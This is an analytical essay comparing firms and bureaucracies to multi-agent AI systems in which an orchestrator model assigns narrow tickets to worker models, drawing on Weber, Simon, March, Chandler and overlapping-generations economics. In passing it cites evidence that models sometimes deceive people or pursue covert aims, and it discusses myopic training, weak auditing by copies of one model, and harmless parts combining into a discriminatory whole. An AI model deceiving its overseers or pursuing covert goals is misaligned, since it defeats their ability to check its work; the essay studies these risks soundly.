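# Firms and Bureaucracies as Precedents for Far-Sighted AI Systems Made of Narrowly Tasked Workers

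## What the comparison claims, and the terms it needs

Firms and government agencies carry out plans that last for decades, mostly through people with narrow jobs and short deadlines. Developers now build some AI systems in a similar way. One AI model makes a plan and assigns small tasks to other models, which have access to little of it. AI researchers have begun to ask how much of what people know about firms applies to such systems, and they have drawn different lessons from the comparison, some hopeful and some not.

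The expansion of Plant Vogtle, a nuclear power station near Waynesboro, Georgia, took eleven years and ended in 2024, when the second of two new reactors began commercial operation, according to the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Plant Vogtle Unit 4 begins commercial operation* (2024). At its peak, the construction brought 9,000 workers to the area, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reported. Few of them needed to think about Georgia's electricity supply in 2060 to do their jobs. People on a large building site can follow much shorter plans. Under the Last Planner System, a construction scheduling method, specific people promise to finish specific work each week, according to the Lean Construction Institute's *The Last Planner System*. Managers then score the week by the share of planned tasks that the crews completed.

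In a smaller example, Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, had set hundreds of AI models to write a browser from scratch by January 2026. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes three roles. Planner models kept reading the code and writing new tasks. Worker models each took one task and finished it, without coordinating with other workers or attending to the overall design. At the end of each cycle, a judge model decided whether to continue. The run lasted close to a week and produced over a million lines of code. A different project, which replaced the framework underneath Cursor's own product, ran for more than three weeks. Fortune (2026) likened the models to a software team.

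### The terms

A *member* is a person or a running instance of an AI model that does part of an organization's work. An electrician at Vogtle was a member of that project in the same sense that a Cursor worker was a member of the browser project. A member is *narrowly tasked* if somebody gives it a small, bounded job and judges it on that job alone. The *horizon* of a member or system is how far in the future the results it works toward lie. A crew with a horizon of a week may belong to a project with a horizon of decades.

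A *far-sighted system* is one whose actions over time add up to the pursuit of a distant goal, whatever its members aim at. The definition concerns only conduct, for a reason found in *Theory of the Firm* (1976), an economic analysis of how owners and managers deal with each other. In it, Jensen and Meckling warned against treating a firm as an individual. They described a firm as a legal fiction, a centre for many contracts, within which people with conflicting aims reach some kind of balance. Its "behavior" resembles that of a market. They remarked that people often mistake organizations for persons with intentions, though hardly anyone makes that mistake about the wheat market. Calling the Vogtle project far-sighted therefore means that eleven years of orders, contracts and welds fitted together into a working power station, whether or not anybody had the whole of it in mind.

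On the AI side, the *orchestrator* is the model that holds the overall goal, divides the work and assigns the parts. A *worker model* is a model instance that completes one part and returns the result. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide for developers, calls worker models "subagents". Each has its own context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, and sends back only a condensed version of what it found. This keeps the orchestrator's context free for the main task, but it also means the orchestrator never receives most of the text its workers processed.

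The plan can be stored outside a running model. *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration* (Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock, 2026) describes Symphony, a program OpenAI's engineers use to start a coding agent for every open ticket (one entry in a list of tasks) on a project board. For a large job, an agent studies the code and writes a plan. Once the engineers are happy with it, the agent breaks the plan into a tree of tickets, some of which must wait for others. In one case, agents began to upgrade a software library only after the migration it depended on was complete. Symphony dispatches the work with an ordinary scheduler. So a model acts as orchestrator while it plans, and afterwards the dependencies between tickets determine when each task can start.

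The terms *principal* and *agent* come from economics. Jensen and Meckling define an agency relationship as a contract under which one party, the principal, engages another, the agent, to perform a service and gives the agent some power to make decisions. If both parties look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal can spend money on monitoring the agent, and the agent can spend money on guarantees, but some loss usually remains. The problem exists at every level of a firm, so one person can be both principal and agent. A foreman, for example, is the site manager's agent and the crew's principal.

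Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, apply this vocabulary to AI, with the orchestrator as principal and its worker models as agents. They call the gap between what the principal intended and what the system did *agency loss*, and attribute it to agents having both information that the principal lacks and goals that diverge from the principal's. Private information is easy to find in these systems, since a worker has read files that the orchestrator has not. The claim that goals diverge is less secure. Rauba and colleagues base it on evidence that models sometimes deceive people or pursue covert aims, but how often a worker model does either on an ordinary ticket is an open question. Some agency loss would occur even if no worker did, because a worker with no goals of its own can still misread its ticket.

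AI engineers call any model that acts through tools an agent. This includes the orchestrator, which economists would call a principal because it gives the orders.

### What "short-term" can mean

Someone who says that a firm runs on short-term people may mean that its workers have short tasks, will soon leave, or care only about near-term results. Any one of these can easily be true without the others, and a good deal of confusion about firms and AI comes from switching between these meanings.

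The length of a task is separate from how long the worker stays in the post. An electrician may do week-long jobs for the same employer for thirty years, while an official who serves a single four-year term may spend all of it on one reform. The same distinction applies to AI systems. In Anthropic's guide, an orchestrator starts a subagent for one bounded subtask, and the subagent ends when it has returned its result. The guide's "teammates" instead persist across many assignments, which they take from a queue, and build up knowledge of their part of the code.

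A member is a *myopic agent* if it chooses only by what happens within its current task or episode. (An episode is one self-contained run of a task in training.) *Open Problems with Myopia*, an essay on whether AI of this kind would be safer, gives a toy example of a button that brings a reward of 1 in this episode and a loss of 10 in the next. A myopic agent that wants reward always presses the button, while an agent that counts both episodes doesn't, because pressing it leads to a net loss of 9.

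The ordinary employee has short tasks but is not myopic. An electrician who could save an hour by skipping a test, but might lose the job next month as a result, has a strong reason to think beyond the task. Most employees would not take such a shortcut. Wages, references, promotion and pensions all come after the current week, as would any shame at having caused a fire.

For a worker model the answer is much less clear. *Myopic optimization* trains an AI system to weigh only the reward of its next action, whereas the usual method also credits an action with the rewards that come after it. *MONA* (2025) combines myopic optimization with a reward that reflects an overseer's view of where the action will lead, so that the foresight comes from the overseer. But *Open Problems with Myopia* separates myopic training from myopic cognition, and holds that the training may produce the cognition without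 guaranteeing it. A short ticket is even less of a guarantee. It limits the model's task, and probably how long the model runs, but doesn't determine what the model would do if it met the button.

The narrowness of the task is not fixed either. Kotliarskyi and colleagues found that treating agents as rigid steps in a process worked badly, because the models could handle bigger problems than those steps allowed. They moved towards giving agents objectives, as a good manager would with a direct report. Developers choose whether to build systems from narrowly tasked workers, and they may do so less often as models improve.

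### Three inferences from firms

The comparison can serve as an *existence proof*. Firms pursue long-term goals through members with short-term ones, so a far-sighted whole doesn't need far-sighted parts. If the same holds for AI systems, developers would not need a model that can work for months to complete a project that lasts months. But giving every model only short tasks would not keep the whole system short-sighted, which is a concern for people worried about AI systems with long-range goals.

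Firms directly support a weaker claim than the slogan, though. Vogtle is evidence that thousands of narrowly tasked people can build something over eleven years when planners above them manage the schedule. It is not evidence that 9,000 strictly myopic people could have done it, or that they could have done it without the planners. The strong version of the inference needs cases in which nobody in the organization had a horizon as long as the organization's. Such cases may exist, but ordinary building projects are not among them.

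A second inference is a *warning* that harmless parts do not guarantee a harmless whole. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) claim in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* that alignment "does not compose by default". Alignment here means that a model's behavior meets the standards its developers set. An *AI organization* is a group of AI agents with different roles that communicate and work towards one goal. In an imaginary bank, one clerk groups loan applicants by postcode, and another sets an interest rate for each group from its past defaults. Together they may end up charging one ethnic group more, although neither clerk's instructions mention ethnicity and neither would have agreed to such a policy.

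The warning needs less evidence than the existence proof does. It is only that harmless members don't guarantee a harmless whole, and one clear counterexample is enough to show that. The warning therefore doesn't establish how often harmless members make a harmful whole, or whether a group usually behaves worse than one member working alone.

Firms also serve as a *source of designs*. *Artificial Organisations* (2026) observes that institutions become reliable through their structure, without first perfecting anyone's character. They separate duties, assign some members to find fault with others' work, restrict who sees which information, and hold regular audits. The paper proposes building AI systems the same way. Budgets also belong on the list; Jensen and Meckling count budget restrictions, pay policies and operating rules among the ways a principal keeps an agent in check.

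This is the most useful of the inferences and the easiest to get wrong, because a borrowed device may not work in its new setting. Lin reports that Cursor's developers first modelled their systems on organizational design and distributed computing, and that some of what they borrowed did not work for agents.

### When a precedent carries over

All three inferences are arguments from analogy. Philosophers call the familiar case the source and the new case the target, so here firms are the source and AI systems are the target. Counting similarities is a poor way to judge such an argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example in which "has the same color as", applied to swans, obeys the same formal rules as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of the same color often gather in groups, but that is no reason to conclude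 that congruent line segments do.

The better test in the encyclopedia comes from the philosopher Paul Bartha and has two conditions. First, in the source, there must be a clear connection between the features the two cases share and the further feature being inferred. Second, there must be reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, with no critical difference to prevent it. Mary Hesse, an earlier philosopher of science, required the connection to be causal. That is too strict as a general rule, since mathematicians also use analogies, but it suits organizations well. A precedent from firms carries over to an AI system only to the extent that the mechanism that produced the result in firms is also present in the AI system.

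Courts reason this way. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a woman who fell ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it, because the manufacturer could have foreseen such harm and the customer had no chance to inspect the contents. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair led to the collapse of a lift. It did not cover a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about the defects. The opportunity to inspect decided the cases, so the lift was treated like the bottle of ginger beer rather than the crane, even though it looks much more like a crane.

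The same test applies to the devices that developers might borrow from firms. A spending limit works because a member without money cannot buy things, which is as true of a worker model as of a clerk. A bonus works because the employee wants the money, so to borrow it, a developer would have to show that something in the model plays the role of that desire. An audit works partly because the auditor does not make the same mistakes as the person audited, but a second instance of the same model may make the same mistakes as the first.

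A difference between employees and models can therefore invalidate one inference without affecting another. Hesse thought that an analogy fails if the target lacks an essential feature of the source. According to the encyclopedia, however, which features are essential depends on how the analogy is used. If the two clerks in the bank were instances of one model, that would be a serious problem for anyone relying on one to check the other. It wouldn't affect the warning, because the two instructions would still combine to the same effect.

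Analogies also differ in how much they can support. An engineer can build a system of water pipes that follows the same equations as the stresses in a planned structure, and use it to predict those stresses, within the limits of the idealization. Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that other planets may have inhabitants because they too orbit the sun and turn on an axis. His analogy supports much less, giving a reason to look for inhabitants but little else. Most comparisons between firms and AI systems are closer to Reid's argument than to the pipes, because nobody has equations that cover both firms and AI systems. They can support more where the mechanism is as simple as a spending limit.

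The kinds of evidence address different parts of this test. Organization theory describes where a firm keeps a long-range aim that most of its staff don't have in mind. It therefore identifies mechanisms to look for, though it less often measures them. Economic models state conditions under which self-interested or soon-departing members serve a distant goal. Their conclusions follow strictly from their assumptions, so it is the assumptions that need checking against AI systems. Case histories and field data can show that a mechanism operated in real firms and governments, and sometimes how often it failed, but many causes act at once in each case. Trials can vary one factor and hold the rest steady, but they involve smaller tasks and shorter time spans than a power station requires. Trials on AI models test the target directly and rely much less on analogy. Arguments from how models differ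 from employees, chiefly that developers can copy them, run them fast and fill an organization with near-identical ones, look for critical differences. These arguments can defeat an inference from firms, but observation is needed to find out what an AI organization does instead.

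## Organization theory: where a firm keeps its long-term aims

Organization theorists have suggested several places where a firm or agency can keep an aim that most of its members never think about. The aim may be kept in the positions people hold, the orders they receive, the way work is divided, their habits, or the minds of a few people at the top. These accounts differ in what members must know, what is stored outside them, and who can change the aim.

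### Offices that outlast their holders

The German sociologist Max Weber described bureaucracy in terms of its offices rather than the people who hold them. Rules fix each office's duties and powers, and its money and papers are separate from the official's own. In *Bureaucracy* (1921), Weber remarked that an office, once it exists, tends to continue and pass to a new holder. The wording is firmer in Roth and Wittich's translation, *Economy and Society* (1968), where a vacancy always leads to a new appointment.

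An official needs specialized training and knowledge of the office's general rules, which any qualified person can learn. The files record past business. If an official dies halfway through a case, a successor can use the file and the rules to continue it without knowing the agency's aims for thirty years from now.

In Weber's account, a good part of what keeps a bureaucracy running is its members' habit of painstaking obedience within a familiar sphere, so it does not depend mainly on its files. Followers of the anarchist Mikhail Bakunin hoped to end domination by destroying public documents. Weber called this naive, because people would go on obeying the accustomed rules without the documents.

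In Weber's bureaucracy, officials cannot redirect the organization themselves, and normally only someone at the very top can start or stop it, so it will work for almost anyone who gains control. An occupying army need only replace the top officials. Bismarck spent years in power making his ministers dependent on him, and was surprised, after he resigned, to see them carry on as if somebody had replaced one figure in a machine with another. Such a bureaucracy can keep its ability to carry out long plans for generations, even if a new leader changes those plans within a week.

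Weber's official normally holds the post for life, with a fixed salary, a pension and a chance of promotion, all of which give the official reasons to think beyond the current case. Weber's account is good evidence that an organization can survive the loss of any one member, but he says much less about workers whose involvement ends with the task.

### Orders without reasons

Files and appointments explain how work continues after somebody leaves, but not how a person's daily work comes to serve an aim that somebody else chose years before. The American political scientist Herbert Simon took up that second problem in *Administrative Behavior* (1997; first published in 1947). He pointed out that machine gunners, not majors, do the fighting, yet a major is likely to affect the outcome of a battle more than any single gunner, because the major decides where the gunner will stand and what the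 objective is. The gunner still makes decisions, but takes those two as given.

Simon called such givens the premises of a decision. Value premises concern which ends to pursue, and factual premises concern what will achieve them. An organization sets some of these premises for its members by deciding each member's function, who may make further decisions for that member, and any other limits coordination requires. Simon observed that if ten people build a boat together, each following a private plan, the boat will probably not be seaworthy, and they would do better to share even a very mediocre design. Once a ship has been designed, a shipwright needs to know only the trade and the relevant drawing. The reasons for the design can stay with the designers, who can change a drawing without persuading every shipwright that the change is wise.

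Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, compared administration to play-acting, in which the actor has to know a role and play it. A firm can therefore store an aim in a role, but only if the actor keeps playing it. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, noted that standard theories of organization design don't yet account for language-model agents, which keep to their assigned roles with limited consistency over many turns.

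There is also a limit to how much a superior can settle in advance. In Kaufman, Long and Simon's encyclopedia articles on administration, Herbert Kaufman explains that officials keep so much discretion because directives have to cover broad classes of events. Superiors therefore write them in general terms, and officials supply the specifics. More detailed instructions don't fully solve the problem, because a larger volume of instructions contains more contradictions, and an official can find support in them for almost any course of action. Developers who write long instructions for worker models face a similar difficulty, even if the models do not try to exploit the contradictions.

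This assumes that subordinates accept the premises they receive. Chester Barnard, who ran the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company for two decades, doubted that they always did. Walsh and Brady, in *Chester Barnard revisited*, quote his surprise, in *The Functions of the Executive* (1938), at "how generally orders are disobeyed". On Barnard's account, the person who receives an order decides whether it has authority. Organizations still function because each member has a *zone of indifference*, a range of orders they follow without question. A clerk told to put invoices in date order will probably just do it, but might balk at an order to change the dates.

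Simon's version of this is the *zone of acceptance*. Inside the zone, subordinates take the superior's order as a premise and reason from it. At the boundary, they weigh other things, including what they would lose by refusing. *The Concept of Authority* uses this distinction between the two sets of premises to explain how consent and coercion can coexist.

The zone lets people carry out orders that serve a distant aim they have never heard of. A member must be able to tell an acceptable order from an unacceptable one, but doesn't need to know the reason for it. Superiors can change the orders, but they can't widen the zone simply by decree. Barnard thought experienced executives knew that when an order seems to contradict the organization's main purpose, as people have understood it from past practice, they usually have to explain it, or their staff will carry it out badly or not at all.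 Barnard's members therefore have a rough idea of the purpose and check orders against it.

The check's weakness is that it works on one order at a time. In the imaginary bank with the two clerks, both sets of instructions fall well inside an ordinary clerk's zone. A person or a model in either job would receive no order they would refuse, even if they would have refused the discriminatory policy had somebody stated it.

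### Goals divided into subgoals

*Organizations* (1958), by Herbert Simon and James March, examines how organizations divide up problems. It starts from the premise that people have limited attention, memory and ability to calculate, so nobody can take in all of a large problem. An organization divides the problem until each piece is small enough for someone to handle. *Artificial Organisations* treats a language model's limited context window as a direct counterpart of these human limits.

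Simon had already described the chain that such a division produces, in which each goal is a means to the next. A man contracts a leg muscle to take a step, takes the step to reach a mailbox, goes to the mailbox to post a letter, and posts the letter to tell somebody something. In an organization, different people can pursue different goals in the chain. March and Simon also distinguished operational goals, which are clear enough for people to tell whether an action helps, from goals that are too vague for that. A boiler inspector can work from the goal "inspect forty boilers this month", which may serve the same end as "promote the general welfare", a goal too vague to guide the inspector's work.

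The inspector must know the subgoal and how to recognize that it has been met. The connection between forty inspections and the general welfare is stored outside the inspector, in a plan or in the layout of departments. Whoever divided the goal can divide it differently. Symphony's tree of tickets is an unusually pure case because it explicitly records how the tasks fit together.

March and Simon identified two problems with dividing a goal into subgoals. People who spend all day on a subgoal come to treat it as the goal, and they notice mainly the facts that bear on it. They also draw conclusions from evidence and pass up only the conclusions, which March and Simon called *uncertainty absorption*. Whoever receives the report can't easily tell how well supported it is. An orchestrator that reads only its workers' summaries is in the same position. If the goal was divided badly, the people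 best placed to notice may not know what the division was for, and the person who does know may never see the evidence.

### Why stable parts help

Dividing a task takes extra effort, so it is worthwhile only if it saves more effort than it adds. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) describes two imaginary watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Customers keep telephoning, and whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer, it falls to pieces. Hora builds subassemblies of ten parts that hold together when finished, joins ten of these into a larger subassembly, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When Hora answers a call, only the unfinished subassembly falls apart.

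If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, Tempus assembles 1,000 parts without interruption in about 44 attempts per million, while Hora completes a ten-part assembly in nine attempts out of ten. However, Hora must complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small, ten larger and the final one), compared with one for Tempus. Simon also estimated that an interruption loses Tempus about 100 parts and Hora about five. Combining these ratios, he concluded that Tempus takes roughly 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch.

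An exact count gives about half of that. If $p$ is the chance of interruption at each part, the average number of parts a watchmaker must add to get $n$ in a row without a call is

$$\frac{(1-p)^{-n}-1}{p}$$

For Tempus $n$ is 1,000. For Hora $n$ is ten, and the result must be multiplied by 111.

| Chance of interruption per part | Parts Tempus adds per watch | Parts Hora adds per watch | Tempus's time relative to Hora's |
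|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,720 | about 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 100 | about 2.3 million | about 1,174 | about 2,000 |

Simon's figure is too high because he counted only five parts for each of Hora's attempts, although most attempts run to the full ten. *Artificial Organisations* repeats his figure of 4,000. The error doesn't affect the lesson. The table also shows that Hora is slower when there are no interruptions, because joining the subassemblies takes 110 extra steps. The two methods take equally long at about one interruption per 5,000 parts. When interruptions are more frequent, Tempus's losses grow very quickly, because the chance of an unbroken run shrinks exponentially with its length.

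A resignation, a reassignment, or a worker model reaching the end of its context can interrupt an organization's work, as the telephone does in the watchmaker example. Whether the work survives depends on the example's assumption that a finished subassembly stays finished. Cutting a project into short tasks doesn't by itself produce such stable parts. A tested component with a clear description can be set aside until somebody needs it, but half a design that only its author understands, however small, is likely to be lost when work stops, like one of Tempus's unfinished watches.

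The example also assumes that the parts will make a watch. Simon applied the same argument to biological evolution, where nobody has a design, and stressed that complex forms could arise from simple ones by random processes. Forms that hold together survive and become material for larger forms. He warned against taking the numbers seriously in that setting. Stability can explain why work accumulates, but something else has to select the parts if the work is to accumulate towards a chosen end.

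Another of Simon's examples shows one way to do that. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, and a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs fifty billion billion attempts on average. If each dial clicks when it reaches its correct setting, the average falls to 500, because the burglar can solve each dial separately. Narrow tasks suit problems that give a reliable sign when each part is solved. A passing software test is such a sign, provided that it checks what the whole program needs.

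### Near-decomposability

The less a firm's parts affect each other, the more a manager can leave them alone. Simon called a system *nearly decomposable* if the interactions between its subsystems are weak but not negligible compared with those inside each subsystem. Each subsystem then behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run is affected by them only through their aggregate behavior.

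Simon's illustration is a perfectly insulated building. Thick walls divide it into rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room will settle at its own temperature within a few hours, but large differences between rooms will remain. After several days, the whole building will be at nearly the same temperature. The mathematical version is a table of the rates of heat flow between each pair of cubicles. When cubicles in the same room are listed together, the large numbers form square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some small number, $\varepsilon$. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track how temperatures change throughout the building.

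Simon compared departments to the rooms because most employees deal mainly with a few superiors, subordinates and colleagues. This is one reason horizons can differ by level. People within a department respond to changes by the hour, but change between departments is slower, and a manager can follow it through a few summary figures such as spending and completed work. For example, a site manager planning months ahead doesn't need to know what each electrician will do on a given day.

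But the thermometer is a sufficient summary only if the important interactions happen inside the rooms, and in the imaginary bank they did not. Simon remarked that nearly decomposable systems are common in nature but make up a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems. Developers would have to find out whether their software project is nearly decomposable, and they might learn the answer only when two separately finished components fail to work together.

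### Routines

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that a firm keeps its know-how mainly by using it repeatedly, rather than by recording it in documents and plans. A *routine* is a settled procedure that an organization keeps repeating even as its staff change. To take part, a member must be able to do a job and recognize the signals that call for it, such as an order form, a gauge reading or a nod from a colleague. Nobody needs to know the whole routine, and perhaps nobody could write it down.

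Much of this memory is spread across the skills of a firm's members, and the rest is in equipment, layouts and records. Colleagues and working examples can help a newcomer learn a vacant job, but a firm can lose a routine if someone leaves with knowledge that nobody else had. Managers can order a change to a routine, but Nelson and Winter warned that this may be disruptive, because a routine is also a kind of truce. People have settled who does what and how hard they will work, and a new procedure reopens the argument.

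Routines may be the closest thing in this literature to far-sighted conduct by an organization with no far-sighted members. Suppose an inspector checks a dam every spring using a list that an engineer, now dead, wrote sixty years ago. The inspector has never wondered why item nine is on the list, but the inspection may still prevent a failure decades from now. The inspector would also keep checking item nine if a later repair had made it useless. The routine preserves the results of someone's foresight, or of past trial and error, but it doesn't help in situations that neither prepared it for.

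A worker model that stops running when it returns its result doesn't build up skill by repeating a job. Its developers would have to keep the routine in written instructions, code or further training. That makes AI systems more like Weber's bureaucracies, which rely on files, than like Nelson and Winter's firms, and it means the unwritten part of a human routine may not transfer to AI systems.

### Executives with time to plan

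In *Strategy and Structure* (1962), the business historian Alfred Chandler studied how Du Pont, General Motors, Standard Oil of New Jersey and Sears, Roebuck reorganized as they grew. He distinguished strategic decisions, which set long-term goals and allocate resources for the whole enterprise, from operating decisions, which use resources already allocated. Before reorganizing, companies often had the same senior people make both. As a company added products and regions, daily problems took up the time these people needed for planning.

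The remedy was to create divisions, each responsible for a product line or a territory, with a general office above them. A division manager had to know the division's own market, its budget and the results the general office expected. The general office held the plan for the whole company and could change it, if necessary by moving money between divisions. Its executives were free of most operating work and had the time and information to look further ahead.

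On Chandler's account, a far-sighted firm needs some far-sighted members, but only a few. His account therefore supports the modest form of the existence proof, with planners at the top, but not the strong form. Cursor's division of labor between planner and worker models is closer to Chandler's firms than to the dam inspector. Someone who wanted to know such a system's aims could reasonably start with the planners.

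### Firms without a plan

Richard Cyert and James March questioned an assumption made to varying degrees in the accounts so far, that a firm has a long-term aim to store. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), they described a firm as a coalition whose members want different things and never fully settle their differences. The sales staff want to satisfy customers, which means frequent changes to the schedule, while the production staff want steady output. The firm attends to one goal when complaints about it become pressing and to the other later, rather than working out the best balance. The contradiction can persist for years because the two goals rarely come up together.

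Cyert and March also thought that firms avoid having to predict the distant future. Managers follow rules that respond to recent feedback, and when a problem appears they search for a solution, usually close to the symptom or to current practice. If that is how most firms work, a company that survives for a century may have done so through a long series of short-term repairs.

Henry Mintzberg defined strategy as a pattern in a stream of decisions, so an organization can have a strategy whether or not anyone intended it. A *deliberate* strategy is an intention that people carried out, and an *emergent* one is a pattern that formed without such an intention. One of Mintzberg's examples is the National Film Board of Canada. When a film came out longer than planned, the board turned to cinemas to distribute it. Other filmmakers took up the idea, and in time the board had a strategy of making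 feature films. Intel's exit from memory chips is a similar case, since it was under way before the company's top managers decided on it.

Barnard ended up close to this position. In a 1956 letter that Walsh and Brady quote, he wrote that most of what happens in economics, politics and social life is "autonomously determined", and that deliberate intelligence can be applied only at the margin. He acknowledged that this was a striking view for someone who had spent most of his life in the Bell Telephone System, which he considered extremely planned. He added that such undirected order need not be constructive, or even well adapted.

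If this view is right, a firm's far-sightedness is partly an observer's construction. Simon's *Administrative Behavior* gives the example of a recreation department head who may never weigh children's health against the prevention of delinquency. But if the program consists mostly of athletics for adolescent boys, an observer can work out how much weight each objective received, and those weights describe the decisions accurately. An observer who looks back over forty years of a company's decisions can likewise infer a long-term goal, and has a great deal of freedom to choose one that fits.

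The term *far-sighted system* still has meaning here, since it refers to conduct and requires no shared intention. But a pattern found afterwards is weak evidence of far-sightedness. The evidence is better if somebody could name the goal in advance, or if the organization returned to it after a disturbance. A project to build a power station does well on both tests, because the drawings show the end state before construction starts, and when a supplier fails, managers look for another way to reach the same end. The film board's move into features does badly on the first test. Cyert, March and Mintzberg seem most persuasive about what a firm will be selling in twenty years, and least persuasive about large physical projects, where thousands of parts must fit a design. Their view implies that reading an AI orchestrator's plan would reveal a deliberate strategy, but could miss a direction that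 emerged from the workers' separate choices.

### From possible mechanisms to frequencies

These theories can explain how a long-term aim could pass from one generation of members to the next, or from a planner to someone who knows nothing about the plan, but they seldom indicate how often it does. *Weberian Bureaucracy* (Sager and Rosser 2021) explains that Weber's bureaucracy is an ideal type, a model built from selected features of administration. Because it is not an average of real agencies, we can't use it to estimate how many successors read the file. Barnard reported widespread disobedience but gave no rate. Simon chose the one-in-a-hundred chance of interruption for the sake of the arithmetic, and the table shows that the answer depends almost entirely on that choice.

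In his 1978 Nobel lecture, Simon complained that the descriptive theory of decision making, including the theory of the firm, was still weak and backward, and that many of the people working on it came from outside economics. By then, economists were building formal models of some of the same problems. The models left out much of what Barnard had noticed about actual offices, but economists could use them to ask how much of a leader's intention is lost at each level of a hierarchy, and what would persuade employees to care about results that arrive after they retire.

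## Economic models: why short-term employees serve long-term ends, and when they do not

Economists who model organizations often assume that each member does whatever is best for that member, then work out when such people would do what the organization needs anyway. If a selfish clerk with a year left in the job would still do it well, the organization doesn't have to rely on the clerk's foresight or good character. If an office works even though the theory predicts that such a clerk would do the job badly, the office must be relying on something the theory leaves out.

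These theories are hardest to apply to an AI worker model that stops running when it returns its result. It has no wage, no career and no later period in which anyone could reward or punish it. Where economists attribute an employee's good conduct to one of these, developers have to get it from training the model or checking its work.

### Careers that overlap

Someone about to retire has little to fear from colleagues, and in most organizations everyone now employed will leave within a few decades. In *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, Cremer (1986) argued that people with limited careers will still cooperate more than they would in a one-off encounter, provided the organization goes on indefinitely.

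In a simple model, an office has two members, one young and one old. Each member serves two periods, first as the young one and then as the old one, and only the young member works. Working takes effort valued at 3 and produces output worth 4, which the two share equally. A young member who works therefore gives up 3, receives 2 and ends the period 1 worse off, so a person who served for only one period would shirk.

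A member who stays for two periods, however, can gain by working in the first. If the next recruit works too, the member receives 2 in the second period for no effort, for a total of −1 + 2 = 1. If the next recruit refuses to work for anyone who shirked, a member who shirks gets a total of 0. Each member looks only one period ahead, but the office can continue this way for centuries.

The office can keep its recruits working only if nobody knows when it will close. If the date is known, the recruit in the final period has no successor and so shirks. The recruit before that expects nothing from the last one and shirks too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier recruit. If the date is uncertain and the office has a chance $q$ of surviving into the next period, working is worth $-1 + 2q$, which is positive when $q$ is above one half.

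Recruits must also know how earlier members behaved, not only whether the current old member worked. Suppose each recruit sees only the current old member's record and follows the rule "work if the old member worked, otherwise shirk". A recruit who finds a shirker and obeys the rule gets 0, because the next recruit will see a shirker and shirk too. Working instead brings −1 now and 2 later. The recruit does better by working, so the threat to punish shirkers is not credible. It becomes credible if recruits know the longer record, because they can then excuse a member who shirked only to punish a shirker, and that member loses nothing by carrying out the punishment.

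The organization also needs a reliable source for this record. Lagunoff and Matsui (2001), in *Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games*, studied organizations whose recruits have witnessed nothing from before their own tenure, so the analysis has to include memory and communication. In the office above, a recruit can't rely on asking an old member, because one who shirked would gain 2 from a convincing lie. Weber's files would help if someone other than the old member kept them.

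So far the example explains steady work, but with a small addition it can also explain the pursuit of a distant goal. Suppose recruits also expect each young member to plant trees that will mature in eighty years, and planting lowers the member's payoff by 0.5. A career of working and planting is still worth 0.5, while refusing leads to a payoff of 0. Members would plant trees for people they will never meet, as long as planting lowered their own payoff by no more than 1, because it keeps the goodwill of someone they will meet soon. This is about as close as economic theory comes to the strong form of the existence proof, in which nobody's horizon is as long as the organization's.

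But the same members would also perform a useless ritual if it took no more effort than the trees and their successors expected it. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved that if members live long enough and overlap for long enough, they can sustain approximately any outcome that benefits them all. That includes an agreement to do very little, even when this hurts the owners or the public. The theory explains why members keep to a standard, but somebody still has to choose a good one.

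Cremer also concluded that it can be best to give the youngest workers the hardest tasks. In the example, a member in the last period has nothing left to lose, so the hard work has to come from people who still have a future in the office. A worker model that runs for only one ticket is always in its last period. A persistent "teammate" like the one Anthropic describes has later assignments, but they would discipline it only if it wanted something from them.

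### A name that outlives its owners

In *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, Kreps (1990) considered a seller who will soon be gone and, unlike the workers in Cremer's office, has no colleagues to enforce good conduct. A customer decides whether to trust the seller, who can then deal honestly or cheat. A seller who expected to trade forever would have a reason to be honest, because customers could refuse to deal with a known cheat, but someone in business for a single year has no such reason.

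Kreps avoided this problem by separating the reputation from the person. Customers trust a name, which one seller can sell to the next. A seller who buys the name can resell it at the end of the year for the same price if customers still trust it, but if the seller has cheated, the name is worthless.

Suppose honest trade brings in 10 a year, cheating brings in 15, and a seller without a good name earns nothing because nobody will deal with them. A seller who buys a good name for $p$ and trades honestly earns 10 and then resells the name for $p$, while one who cheats earns 15 but has no good name left to sell. Honesty is more profitable whenever $p$ is above 5, or above 5.5 if money earns 10% interest over the year.

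The price could be far higher than that. At 10% interest, a newcomer would pay up to 110 for the name, the present value of earning 10 every year forever. An owner who will leave in December therefore has a reason to protect trade decades from now, even if they think only about the name's sale price.

The value of a firm's name depends on what the next owner expects, and the next owner relies in turn on the one after. If people come to believe that nobody will want the name next year, this year's owner has no reason to be honest, so customers stop trusting the name and it becomes worthless immediately. A known final year has the same effect here as in Cremer's office.

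For the sale price of a firm's name to deter its owner from cheating, customers must also learn of any cheating before the sale. They don't need to know who owns the name. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name, and finds that names are actively traded when customers can't observe changes of ownership. Customers may then be relying on a record that a previous owner built.

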